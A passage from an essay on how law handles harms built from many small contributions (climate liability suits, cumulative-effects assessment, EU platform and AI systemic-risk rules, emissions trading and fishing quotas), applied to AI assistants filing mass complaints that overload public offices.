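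They also doubted that the order would reduce emissions. Shell could have obeyed it by reselling less fuel from other producers, who could then have sold that fuel to the same customers. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

A Paris court faced the same difficulty in June 2026, in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. The Sabin Center's *Climate Litigation* blog describes the judgment as "recognizing Scope 3, reserving the remedy". Judges seem more willing to accept that a company shares responsibility for its customers' emissions than to tell it how much less to sell.

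### A Peruvian house and a German power company

*Lliuya v. RWE* did not raise the question of future sales, because the claimant wanted money for the effects of past emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide whose house in Huaraz, Peru, lies below Palcacocha, a glacial lake. Melting ice has enlarged the lake, and an avalanche into it could send a flood down the valley. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025) calls Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide.

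Lliuya relied on studies that put RWE's share of global emissions since the start of industrialisation at about 0.5%, according to Heuking's *ESG* (2025). He asked the court to declare that RWE must pay the same share, roughly €17,000, of the cost of protecting his property from a flood. To recover the full cost this way, he would have had to win against 200 companies with emissions as large as RWE's. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that the appeal court saw no abuse of rights in a claim for such a small share.

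The regional court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, the court reasoned that the flood risk would exist even if RWE had emitted nothing, that no one can trace a particular harm to a particular emitter because everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere, and that even a large emitter's contribution is too small to matter much. The "but for" test usually leads to these results when many parties contribute to a harm.

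The higher regional court in Hamm disagreed, decided to hear evidence, and inspected the house and the lake. In May 2025 it concluded that German property law can require a large emitter to help prevent damage on the other side of the world. If the emitter refuses, a court could rule in advance that it must bear the costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions", as Boxel-Woolf (2025) reported for AFP.

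Lliuya still lost because the threat to his house wasn't serious and specific enough for the law to protect him against it. The court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be shallow and slow if it did.

Both sides claimed success. Germanwatch, the campaign group that supported Lliuya, says in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the judges confirmed that major emitters can be liable. RWE (2025) emphasises that the claim failed, and warns that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the passages on liability were *obiter dicta* (remarks not needed to decide the case) and don't bind other judges.

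The ruling is probably more important than Morgan Lewis suggests, because the court answered in detail the objection that had defeated the claim in Essen. But as of May 2025, no climate suit anywhere had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

### Whether a permit is a defence

RWE's power stations had permits, which the Hamm court treated as relevant but not decisive. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* tells companies that a permit is not a "liability shield". A company with permission to run a plant may still have to pay if the plant's emissions contribute to damage.

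English judges take a similar view of planning permission. In *Coventry v. Lawrence* (2014), the owners of a house sued over noise from motor races at a nearby stadium. The UK Supreme Court held that planning permission is normally no defence, because a planning authority has no power to take away the neighbours' rights. There is a defence if Parliament has authorised an activity that can't be carried on without causing a nuisance.

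American law gives more protection to companies in a heavily regulated field. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to limit five power companies' emissions. The US Supreme Court rejected their nuisance claims under federal common law (rules that federal judges make) because the Clean Air Act had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of regulating such emissions. The companies didn't need to show that the EPA had approved their emissions or even set a limit.

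Legislators can also end a lawsuit directly. New Zealand's Supreme Court had allowed Michael John Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, to take several large emitters to trial. *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* (Barry and Tigre, 2026) reports that Parliament passed a law on 18 August 2026 to stop such litigation.

A large emitter's emissions can therefore be "lawful" in the sense that no regulator forbids them or in the sense that nobody can sue over them. RWE's emissions were lawful in the first sense but possibly not in the second. An AI developer that complies with every AI regulation could be in the same position, unless the legislature has decided that those regulations replace ordinary liability law.

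### From one company's emissions to the damage

The Hamm court never had to decide how much RWE had added to the flood risk. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) set out a method for answering this kind of question and apply it to extreme heat. They compare the world as it was with a simulated world without one company's emissions.

The calculation begins with a database of emissions by "carbon majors", large producers of fossil fuels and cement. The database covers emissions from the companies' operations and from their customers' use of the fuel, and it attributes 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon to Chevron from 1920 to 2020. A simple climate model then estimates global temperatures with and without those emissions. By this estimate, Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

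Next, they use 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to translate global warming into local heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they estimate how much income the extra heat cost. In the tropics, a rise of 1°C on those five days reduces economic growth that year by more than one percentage point, while cooler regions lose much less. The estimates allow for economies recovering within two or three years.

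According to these estimates, extreme heat caused by 111 companies' emissions cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. Saudi Aramco, Gazprom and ExxonMobil each caused losses about as large as Chevron's.

Callahan and Mankin's method avoids the "but for" problem by applying the test to the amount of damage instead of to whether any damage occurred. Without Chevron, heatwaves would still have caused damage, but about $2 trillion less, so Chevron is a "but for" cause of that $2 trillion. This works well because losses rise almost in a straight line, with each additional percentage point of historical emissions adding about $834 billion. If the damage had come all at once when emissions passed a threshold, removing one company's emissions would usually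 have made no difference.

The results are less certain for a single event. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions added $3 billion to the losses from the French heatwave of 2003, but the range is from $50 million to about $7 billion. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the range is from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of almost $8 billion. This is a problem for claimants, because many suits concern a single disaster. An Oregon county, for example, is suing over the heatwave that hit the Pacific Northwest in 2021.

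Some of the choices in the calculation are legal or moral. A contributor of 5% of global emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion of losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching agreement on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to the courts. They also don't subtract the benefits of the energy that produced the emissions, although they accept that courts may need to weigh them. In their view, a drug company that fails to warn patients about side effects can't excuse itself by pointing to the people its drug has cured.

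Everett and Tomb (2025), in *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, reject the whole project. They accuse Callahan and Mankin of accepting, without evidence, that industrial emissions cause catastrophic warming, and of offering a blueprint for lawsuits. The first charge is weak, because there is very strong evidence that emissions are warming the planet and intensifying heatwaves. The second is roughly true, since Callahan and Mankin openly aim to inform litigation.

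A better objection is that if Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold much of the same oil, and the world would have been nearly as hot. Callahan and Mankin's simulation of a world without Chevron leaves this out, because it holds everything except the climate constant, including the oil trade. The Hague appeal court refused to limit Shell's sales partly for this reason. The objection seems stronger against an order limiting future sales, which is pointless if it changes nothing, than against liability for past harm. Somebody who dumps waste in a river can't normally avoid paying for the damage by showing that a neighbour would otherwise have dumped the same amount.

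### American suits in December 2026

No American court has yet decided whether such estimates are good enough to win damages from an oil company. Courts are still considering whether state law can apply.

The main case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil for the local costs of climate change, on grounds including nuisance and trespass. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court let the suit continue without giving a view on its "ultimate viability", according to the Climate Litigation Database. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which agreed in February 2026 to consider whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions on the global climate. It will also consider whether it has jurisdiction, according to its summary of *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*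 (2026).

The court heard the case on 5 October 2026, and the justices asked tough questions about the suit's future (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). It had not ruled by early December. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*, the court will probably rule before July 2027 and could rule only on jurisdiction. Justice Alito has withdrawn, so eight justices will decide, and a tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

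The result will matter beyond Boulder because more than 30 similar suits by states, tribes and local governments were pending in February, according to the Sabin Center's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026). State courts disagree about them, and Maryland's highest court upheld the dismissal of several in March.

Many of these suits also accuse the companies of wrongs other than selling fuel, namely misleading the public about climate change and obstructing efforts to cut emissions, as Kusnetz (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. Lying about a product can be unlawful whatever anyone else does. A win on that ground would therefore be weaker evidence that companies can be held liable when their individual acts were all lawful.

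Two states have tried to make oil companies pay by statute instead. Vermont passed the first "climate superfund" law in 2024, after severe floods the previous summer. It was modelled on the federal programme that made petroleum and chemical companies pay to clean up toxic sites, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). New York followed that December with a plan to collect $75 billion over 25 years from large producers, in proportion to their emissions from 2000 to 2024. A company with 2% of the covered emissions would have owed $1.5 billion.

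These laws divide liability by formula, whereas a judge in a damages case would have to do it from evidence. The state doesn't have to prove fault or show that one company's emissions damaged a particular road. It needs only each company's emissions, the total and the amount it wants to collect. As the comparison in *Pending Litigation* shows, both laws exempt companies responsible for less than a billion tonnes, so the state doesn't have to pursue thousands of small contributors.

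New York's law has so far failed in court. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge struck it down because the Clean Air Act doesn't let a state impose liability for emissions from outside its borders. The judge added that charging foreign producers would intrude on federal control of foreign affairs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A second federal judge permanently blocked the law on 23 September. Neither ruling depended on whether the damage was real or the shares were fair. Jones (2026) stresses this about the second ruling in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*. Vermont's law faces two similar challenges. The judge there heard arguments in March but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*.

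### What a similar claim over AI would lack

A claimant using the same methods against AI developers would first need something like the carbon majors database. Researchers can estimate an oil company's emissions from its published production, because burning a barrel of oil releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide. Nobody publishes how many complaints each AI assistant has drafted. A legislature could require large developers to report such numbers, but they would not include complaints drafted with models that people run on their own computers.

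Complaints are also less uniform than tonnes of carbon dioxide, which have the same effect on the climate whoever emits them. One complaint may be a single page about a real mistake, and another may be forty pages without merit. Counting pages instead of complaints would help a little.

Next, the claimant would need to link each developer's share to the damage. The basic queue formula can do this for a single office, but unlike with heat, the damage attributed to each developer doesn't sum to the total. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a month and receives 99, with three assistants writing 33 each. The office has about 99 open cases on average. Without one of the assistants, it would receive 66 a month and have about two open. Callahan and Mankin's method of removing one company from the simulation would therefore attribute 97 of the 99 open cases to each assistant, or 291 in total.

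Once an office is far over its limit, the same method can leave nobody responsible, because the office would still miss its deadlines if any one assistant were removed. A court could divide responsibility by volume in both cases, but that would be a choice about fairness, not a measurement of what each assistant did. Selling spirals in financial markets and institutions that slowly stop serving people don't even have a formula as good as the one for queues.

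A claim against AI developers might have one advantage, because there are likely to be few of them. RWE, one of Europe's largest emitters, produced about 0.5% of global emissions, whereas a popular assistant could easily write half of the complaints an office receives. But a developer is more like an oil company whose customers burn the fuel. The Hague court's doubts about Shell would apply more strongly to a developer, since a user whose assistant refuses to help can switch to a rival's in a minute.

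Most importantly, the claimant would have to say what the developer did wrong. Plaintiffs in American suits accuse oil companies of deception, and the plaintiff in Sindell accused the makers of DES of selling a drug without adequate tests or warnings. A developer whose assistant helps people claim benefits they are owed has done nothing comparable.

New York's approach would avoid that problem, because it doesn't depend on fault. If a surge of complaints cost a court system £50 million a year in additional staff, and three assistants wrote 50%, 30% and 20% of them, their developers would pay £25 million, £15 million and £10 million. The developers could respond by charging users or by refusing to help with complaints, including justified ones. Part of the £50 million would cover justified complaints, which the state arguably should have been paying to hear all along.

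## Assessing cumulative effects before an activity is permitted

Lawsuits and levies mostly come after the damage. Under environmental law, authorities can also add up small contributions beforehand, when somebody asks for permission to build, plant or extract something. They consider the project's cumulative effect, which is its effect combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable activities. Those activities needn't share an owner, a plan or an agreement.

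### Six applications for one river

Suppose a farmer applies to pump 2 litres of water a second from a river. An official who wants to know the cumulative effect would take five steps:

1. Set a boundary in space and time. The official chooses the whole river from the hills to the estuary, in the dry months of the next ten years.
2. Establish a baseline. If nobody pumped, the river would carry 100 litres a second in a dry month.
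3. List the other activities. Ten farms already pump 2 litres a second each, and five others have applied to do the same.
4. Estimate the sum. Sixteen pumps would take 32 litres a second and leave 68.
5. Compare the result with a threshold. The river's trout need 70.

The farmer's pump would take only 2% of the natural flow, so a rule about single pumps would be unlikely to stop it. But the river has room for only five of the six new pumps, and the official still has to decide how to share the water. The official could grant permits in order of application, or let all six farmers pump slightly less, in which case the permits begin to work like a limit on the total.

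The official's early choices about what to count can decide the result, even when the calculation contains no errors. If the boundary takes in only the farmer's village, where two other farms pump, the total is 6 litres a second and the trout look safe. If the official leaves out the other five applications, the total is 22 litres a second and the trout still look safe.

### American rules from 1978 to 2025

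The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required American federal agencies since 1970 to report on the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued binding rules for these reports. Agencies had to consider a project's impact together with that of other projects, whoever was responsible for them. The rules' definition of cumulative impact, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), is very close to a definition of aggregate harm. It covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

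In 2020 the first Trump administration repealed the definition. Its new rules also excluded effects that an agency had no legal power to prevent (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The Biden administration restored the definition in 2022 and kept it in 2024 (Paterson, *After Cumulative Effects*, 2026). In February 2025, CEQ announced that it was withdrawing all its NEPA rules, effective in April. President Trump had just revoked the 1977 executive order directing CEQ to issue them, and CEQ concluded that it had no independent authority to keep them.

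The Council on Environmental Quality made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 public comments on the decision. Some 90,000 were form letters from organised campaigns, and only about 457 were unique. Officials can answer nearly identical letters together, but sorting them would have taken far more work if each sender had asked an AI agent to word the same opinion differently.

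### The Seven County decision

While CEQ was withdrawing its rules, the Supreme Court narrowed what the statute itself requires. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The federal board that approves new railways wrote more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects. An appeals court still threw out the approval because the board hadn't sufficiently considered the additional oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would make possible.

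In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records the vote as 8–0, though three justices agreed only with the result. According to the opinion in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, an agency must study the project at hand and "need not address the effects of separate projects". The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study.

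Two kinds of wider effect may still count. One is a later or more distant effect of the project itself. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2025) gives the example of run-off that harms fish downstream. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) points out the other, which arises when several projects are so closely connected that they are effectively one.

The second exception probably preserves the American rule against splitting a project to avoid a full review. The leading example is a gas pipeline that Tennessee Gas upgraded between 2010 and 2013. The company submitted four proposals, and the energy regulator reviewed each one separately, although the new pieces of pipe formed one continuous upgrade (D.C. Circuit, 2014). The court held that the regulator had to consider the four together because the projects overlapped in time, depended on each other and had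 no natural dividing points (Midpage, *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC*).

But the decision leaves a gap for unconnected projects, which are the harder case. In the river example, an agency that approved one pump could probably ignore the other five applications if a different authority was dealing with them. Paterson calls this "jurisdictional segmentation". A company no longer has to split its project, because the limits of each agency's powers already divide what gets reviewed. Paterson's example is the Keystone XL oil pipeline, for which the State Department estimated emissions of at least 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, from extracting the oil to burning the fuel, which accounted for most of the total. Under *Seven County*, the department could have reported only the emissions from building and running the pipeline.

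The Court's rule has a practical basis, since the railway board can't regulate refineries and hundreds of pages about them may only cause delay. Paterson replies that NEPA exists to inform people, and that in 1989 the Court required the Forest Service to study harm-reducing measures that the Service had no power to impose. Paterson's argument seems stronger than the Court's for aggregate harm, because often no agency has authority over the total, and a legislature is unlikely to grant that authority until somebody has worked out how large the total is.

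### The American position in late 2026

Agencies may still assess cumulative effects, but some have stopped. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced it would curtail such assessments for new energy projects (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). Its chair, Laura Swett, said NEPA "does not require the commission to complete a cumulative effects analysis". At the same meeting the commission acted on connecting data centres to the grid, although the strain they put on local grids is itself a cumulative effect.

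In October, Farber (2026) wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the law had been "dramatically weakened in the past three years". Congress may change it again. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up energy and infrastructure permits (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*), and by 21 November it was before the House, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. States can keep stricter rules. California's transport department still publishes its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* because it is also useful for reviews under state law.

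### Commission v. Ireland and small projects by strangers

European law has moved in the opposite direction. A 1985 directive requires EU countries to assess projects likely to affect the environment significantly, and lets them set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares and new forests below 70. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, objected that many exempt projects could together do serious damage.

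Ireland's forestry rule counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, so one company couldn't avoid an assessment by dividing a large forest into small ones. But several companies could each plant 69 hectares side by side without an assessment. Similarly, American banks add up one customer's cash deposits but not those of several unrelated customers.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), in *Commission v. Ireland*, found the thresholds unlawful. A country may exempt all projects of a certain type only if those projects, "when viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had abused the thresholds, or wait for damage. The foresters and peat companies had done nothing wrong. The state had the duty to consider the total effect, since it had set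 the thresholds and could change them.

The two sides also disagreed about what area to measure the damage against. In the Burren, a rare limestone landscape, a survey had found 59 recent land clearances covering 256 hectares. Ireland answered that this was less than 1% of the Burren's total area of about 30,000 hectares. But 31 of the 59 sites lay in areas that Ireland had proposed to protect. The Court noted that bulldozers had destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains without any assessment, and concluded that the clearances together were likely to have a significant effect.

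The Commission lost its claim about sheep farming. Government subsidies had encouraged farmers in the west of Ireland to keep more sheep, and the Commission said that 60,000 hectares were seriously degraded. Ireland replied that it would be absurd to make a farmer ask permission to add sheep, especially on common land where many farmers have grazing rights. The Court accepted that the growth in sheep farming could harm the environment, but found that the Commission hadn't shown that this growth was a "project".

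Much of what AI agents do doesn't require a permit. Nobody applies for permission before asking an assistant to draft a complaint, so a million people can start doing it without any single decision that an official could review. An assessment therefore has to be tied to some other event, such as the release of a new model or an office's decision to accept complaints online, or take place at regular intervals.

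### European nature reserves

The strictest European rule, the Habitats Directive of 1992, requires authorities to assess any plan or project likely to significantly affect a protected nature site, either alone or "in combination with other plans or projects". They may normally approve it only if they are certain that it won't harm the site. They can make an exception for an overriding public interest, but only if there is no alternative and the country compensates for the damage. NEPA, by contrast, lets an agency approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm.

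Such a rule can halt many projects, as it did in the Netherlands. Farms, traffic and building sites release nitrogen compounds, which settle on protected heaths and bogs and let grasses crowd out rarer plants. Many reserves were already receiving more nitrogen than they could tolerate. From 2015, a national programme let the smallest sources go ahead without a permit, on the assumption that planned measures would reduce total nitrogen. In May 2019, the country's highest administrative court struck the programme down because nobody could be certain that those measures would work. Thousands of building, road and farm projects stalled, though most would have added only a tiny amount of nitrogen.

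When an authority starts adding up the effects of an activity only after a threshold has been crossed, every newcomer adds to the excess, while those who used up the capacity carry on.

### Shifting baselines and findings of insignificance

Strict rules are of little use if the assessments are poor, and many are. In its 1997 handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, the US Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) admitted that the environment was still deteriorating, largely because of cumulative effects, and that past assessments had focused mainly on single projects. In Britain, *Cumulative effects assessment* (Cooper and Sheate, 2002) reviewed 50 environmental statements and found that only about half mentioned cumulative effects.

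One common fault is a shifting baseline. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the phrase in 1995 for his colleagues' habit of treating the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so that each generation accepted a more depleted sea. The same thing can happen in a permit system within a few years. Suppose the official on the river calls any reduction of less than 3% insignificant, and measures it against the current flow. Ten farms already pump, so the river carries 80 litres a second. The next pump would take 2 litres a second, or 2.5% of that, and the one after would take 2.6% of what is left. The official would approve seven new pumps and refuse the eighth, by which time the flow would be down to 66 litres a second, low enough to harm the trout. Measured against the natural flow of 100 litres a second, every pump would take exactly 2%, and the official would never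 refuse anyone. A better baseline is therefore not enough, and the test also has to compare the total reduction with what the trout need.

Assessors can also dismiss a bad result. In *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Murray and colleagues (2018) examined ten assessments of projects in British Columbia. The assessors extremely rarely found significant harm, and they used numerical thresholds for fewer than a tenth of the things they studied. Whenever a project exceeded a threshold, they gave reasons for still judging the effect insignificant. One was that earlier activities had already pushed conditions past the threshold, which should make any further contribution more worrying. Ten assessments from one province can't establish how common this is elsewhere, but the incentive to do it is widespread because the company that wants the permit usually pays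 for the assessment.

Small projects also receive the least scrutiny. CEQ has estimated that about 95% of federal reviews rely on exemptions for types of project that normally do little harm, and that fewer than 1% involve a full impact statement. EPA guidance (2016) recommends matching the depth of a cumulative assessment to the project's own impacts and the resources it affects. This is a sensible way to save effort, since agencies couldn't write a full statement for every small project. But it works badly for harms that consist entirely of small contributions, unless someone occasionally assesses the whole exempt category, as the European Court of Justice required of Ireland.

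Winning in court doesn't guarantee that either. When the Court ruled in 1999, no Irish peat project had ever been assessed. Well over a decade later, the European Commission decided to take Ireland back to court for failing to assess projects including peat extraction.

### Systemic risks on large platforms

The closest equivalents for digital systems are also European. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks critically. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The companies must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish the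 results.

A platform has to assess the combined effect of millions of lawful posts and recommendations on an election, even if it could defend each one. Because the assessment is annual, it also covers the kind of gradual growth that escaped review in the case of the Irish sheep.

But each company assesses only its own service. Suppose ten apps, one after another, each keep a teenager up for an extra half hour. Each company could honestly report a modest effect, while the teenager loses five hours of sleep. The Act does little about such combinations. A board of national regulators and the Commission publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks across platforms, and when a risk involves several platforms, the Commission can invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct, but neither step sets a limit on the combined effect.

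Enforcement has also proceeded one company at a time. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission objected that it had launched the scheme in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry rather than information about its own marketplace. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, not for a poor risk assessment. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the AI model Grok to its service.

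### Systemic risks from AI models

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Since August 2025, they have had to assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It defines such risks partly by a model's reach and by how far harm can spread "at scale", so the number of people using a model is relevant.

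A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code requires signatories to examine four risks for every such model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists a model's number of users and its interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of such risks. A developer could therefore include overloaded courts or simultaneous selling in its assessment, but the code doesn't specifically mention either.

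Assessment again covers one developer's model at a time. If a dozen rival assistants each drafted a twelfth of the benefit office's million complaints, or about 83,000, every developer could truthfully report that its model alone would stay well within the office's limit, even though together they would overload it. A developer can't easily assess the combined load because it doesn't know its rivals' numbers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could ask all twelve for figures and compare the total with what public services can handle, though the Act doesn't require it to. The risk matrix that Schmitz and colleagues propose could help it choose which services to check first.

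The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the same weakness as Ireland's 50 hectares. The compute threshold makes sense for dangers that only the most capable models pose, such as helping someone design a weapon. But a much smaller model can write a forty-page complaint. Under the standard in *Commission v. Ireland*, lawmakers would have to ask whether the models below the threshold, taken together, are unlikely to do serious harm.

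The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even then, a developer won't need a permit to release a model. An official who finds that a river has no water to spare can refuse a permit for another pump, whereas the AI Office has to act against a model that people may already be using, and show that its developer failed to comply.

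## Caps, quotas and rules for shared resources

Under a cap, a regulator first decides how much of an activity to allow in total, then divides that amount among the people who want to do it. The official on the river instead adds up the pumps each time a farmer applies for another one.

Suppose biologists think a lake can lose 10,000 fish a year without its stock shrinking. The regulator sets a limit of 9,000 to allow for error, gives each of 45 boats an allowance of 200 fish, sends inspectors to count the catch at the dock, and fines the skipper of any boat that exceeds its allowance. A boat's 200th fish is lawful and its 201st is not, although catching either does the lake the same harm. To fine a skipper, the regulator needs only the count from the dock. It doesn't have to show that the extra fish damaged the stock, that the skipper was careless or that the skippers had a common plan.

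### Trading allowances

The regulator can also let people sell allowances they don't use. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The regulator caps the total at 120 tons and gives each station 60 one-ton allowances. The older station can cut its emissions for $500 a ton and the newer one for $100 a ton.

Without trading, each station has to cut 40 tons, which costs the older one $20,000 and the newer one $4,000. With trading, the newer station can cut 80 tons for $8,000 and sell its 40 spare allowances to the older one for, say, $300 each. It then makes a profit of $4,000, and the older station pays $12,000 instead of $20,000. The two stations still emit 120 tons in total, but the cuts cost $8,000 instead of $24,000. The regulator doesn't have to know which station can cut more cheaply.

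### Sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide

In 1990 the US Congress created a trading system for power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. It covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units from 1995. From 2000 it capped the emissions of about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Instruments measured the emissions continuously, and owners paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton above their allowances.

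Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that almost every owner complied. Emissions fell by 36% from 1990 to 2004, while coal-fired stations generated 25% more electricity. By 2010, emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. The cuts cost at least 15% less, and perhaps as much as 90% less, than they would have under rules that prescribed how each station reduced its emissions. Luck also helped, because Congress had earlier deregulated the railways, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the east.

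A cap on the total doesn't control where the harm falls, so trading can make the harm worse without changing the total. NBER's *The Cap-and-Trade Sulfur Dioxide Allowances Market Experiment* describes an estimate that emissions in 2002 did $2.4 billion more damage to health than they would have without trading, because trading could shift pollution towards densely populated areas. This is small compared with the programme's benefits, which recent estimates put at $59 billion to $116 billion a year.

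The market itself didn't last. By 2012, court decisions and the new regulations that followed them had caused it to collapse.

The EU has run a similar system for carbon dioxide since 2005, covering power stations, heavy industry and some transport. The cap now falls by 4.3% a year and will fall by 4.4% from 2028, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). These are percentages of a fixed baseline, so the cap shrinks by roughly the same number of tonnes each year and would reach zero around 2040. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the fall to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. By November the EU was softening the reform, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

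Emissions in the sectors the system covers have fallen by about half since 2005, including a 1.3% fall in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. The cap didn't cause all of this decline. Emissions from the German industrial plants in the system fell by 5.5% in 2025, which Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes largely to the weak economy.

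The European system also started badly. Governments had no reliable figures for companies' emissions, so they issued more allowances than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had dropped almost to zero. A regulator trying to cap AI agents' actions would have the same problem at first, since hardly anyone has counted those actions.

### Fishing quotas

A regulator who caps a total without dividing it can start a race. In Alaska's halibut fishery, officials used to close the season once the fleet had caught the year's limit, so every crew tried to catch its fish first. By the early 1990s the season lasted two or three days a year in the main fishing areas. In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual quotas, and the season grew to about eight months. If a benefit office accepted only the first 200,000 complaints each year, people whose AI agents could file just after midnight on 1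 January would probably fill most of the places.

In 2008 the economist Christopher Costello and two colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries. By 2003, those that divided the total catch into individual shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Governments may have introduced shares mostly in fisheries that were easier to manage, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

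Quotas don't help if the limit is too high. In the 1980s scientists overestimated the stock of cod off Newfoundland, and the Canadian government let boats catch too much. The stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. Quotas can also fail when the catch is miscounted. If inspectors count only the fish that crews bring ashore, crews have a reason to throw the less valuable ones overboard, usually dead, and save their quota for better fish.

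### A limit or a price

A regulator can also charge for an activity instead of capping it. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* worked out when each is better. If the regulator knew exactly what it would cost people to cut back, the right fee and the right cap would produce the same total. In practice the regulator has to guess, and if the guess is wrong, a cap still delivers the intended total, but the cuts may be far too expensive. With a fee, nobody has to pay more than the fee for each unit they cut, but the total may end up too high.

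In Weitzman's simplest case, the average advantage of a fee over a cap is

σ² × (c − b) / 2c²,

where c is how quickly the cost of cutting one more ton rises as people cut more, b is how quickly the benefit of cutting one more ton falls, and σ is the typical size of the regulator's error about the cost. Suppose the error is typically $10 a ton and c is $2. If b is $1, a fee does better by $12.50 on average. If b is $5, the result is minus $37.50, so a cap does better.

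A fee suits harms that add up evenly, and a cap suits harms that get much worse past a certain point. Wikimedia faces both kinds. On an ordinary day, each additional gigabyte that crawlers download costs the charity about the same, so charging for heavy use makes sense, and Wikimedia does sell high-volume access. When its connections are nearly full, as they were after Jimmy Carter's death, slightly more traffic slows the site for many readers, so a cap is safer. The same is true of a court near capacity, where fees would also keep poorer people out.

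### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

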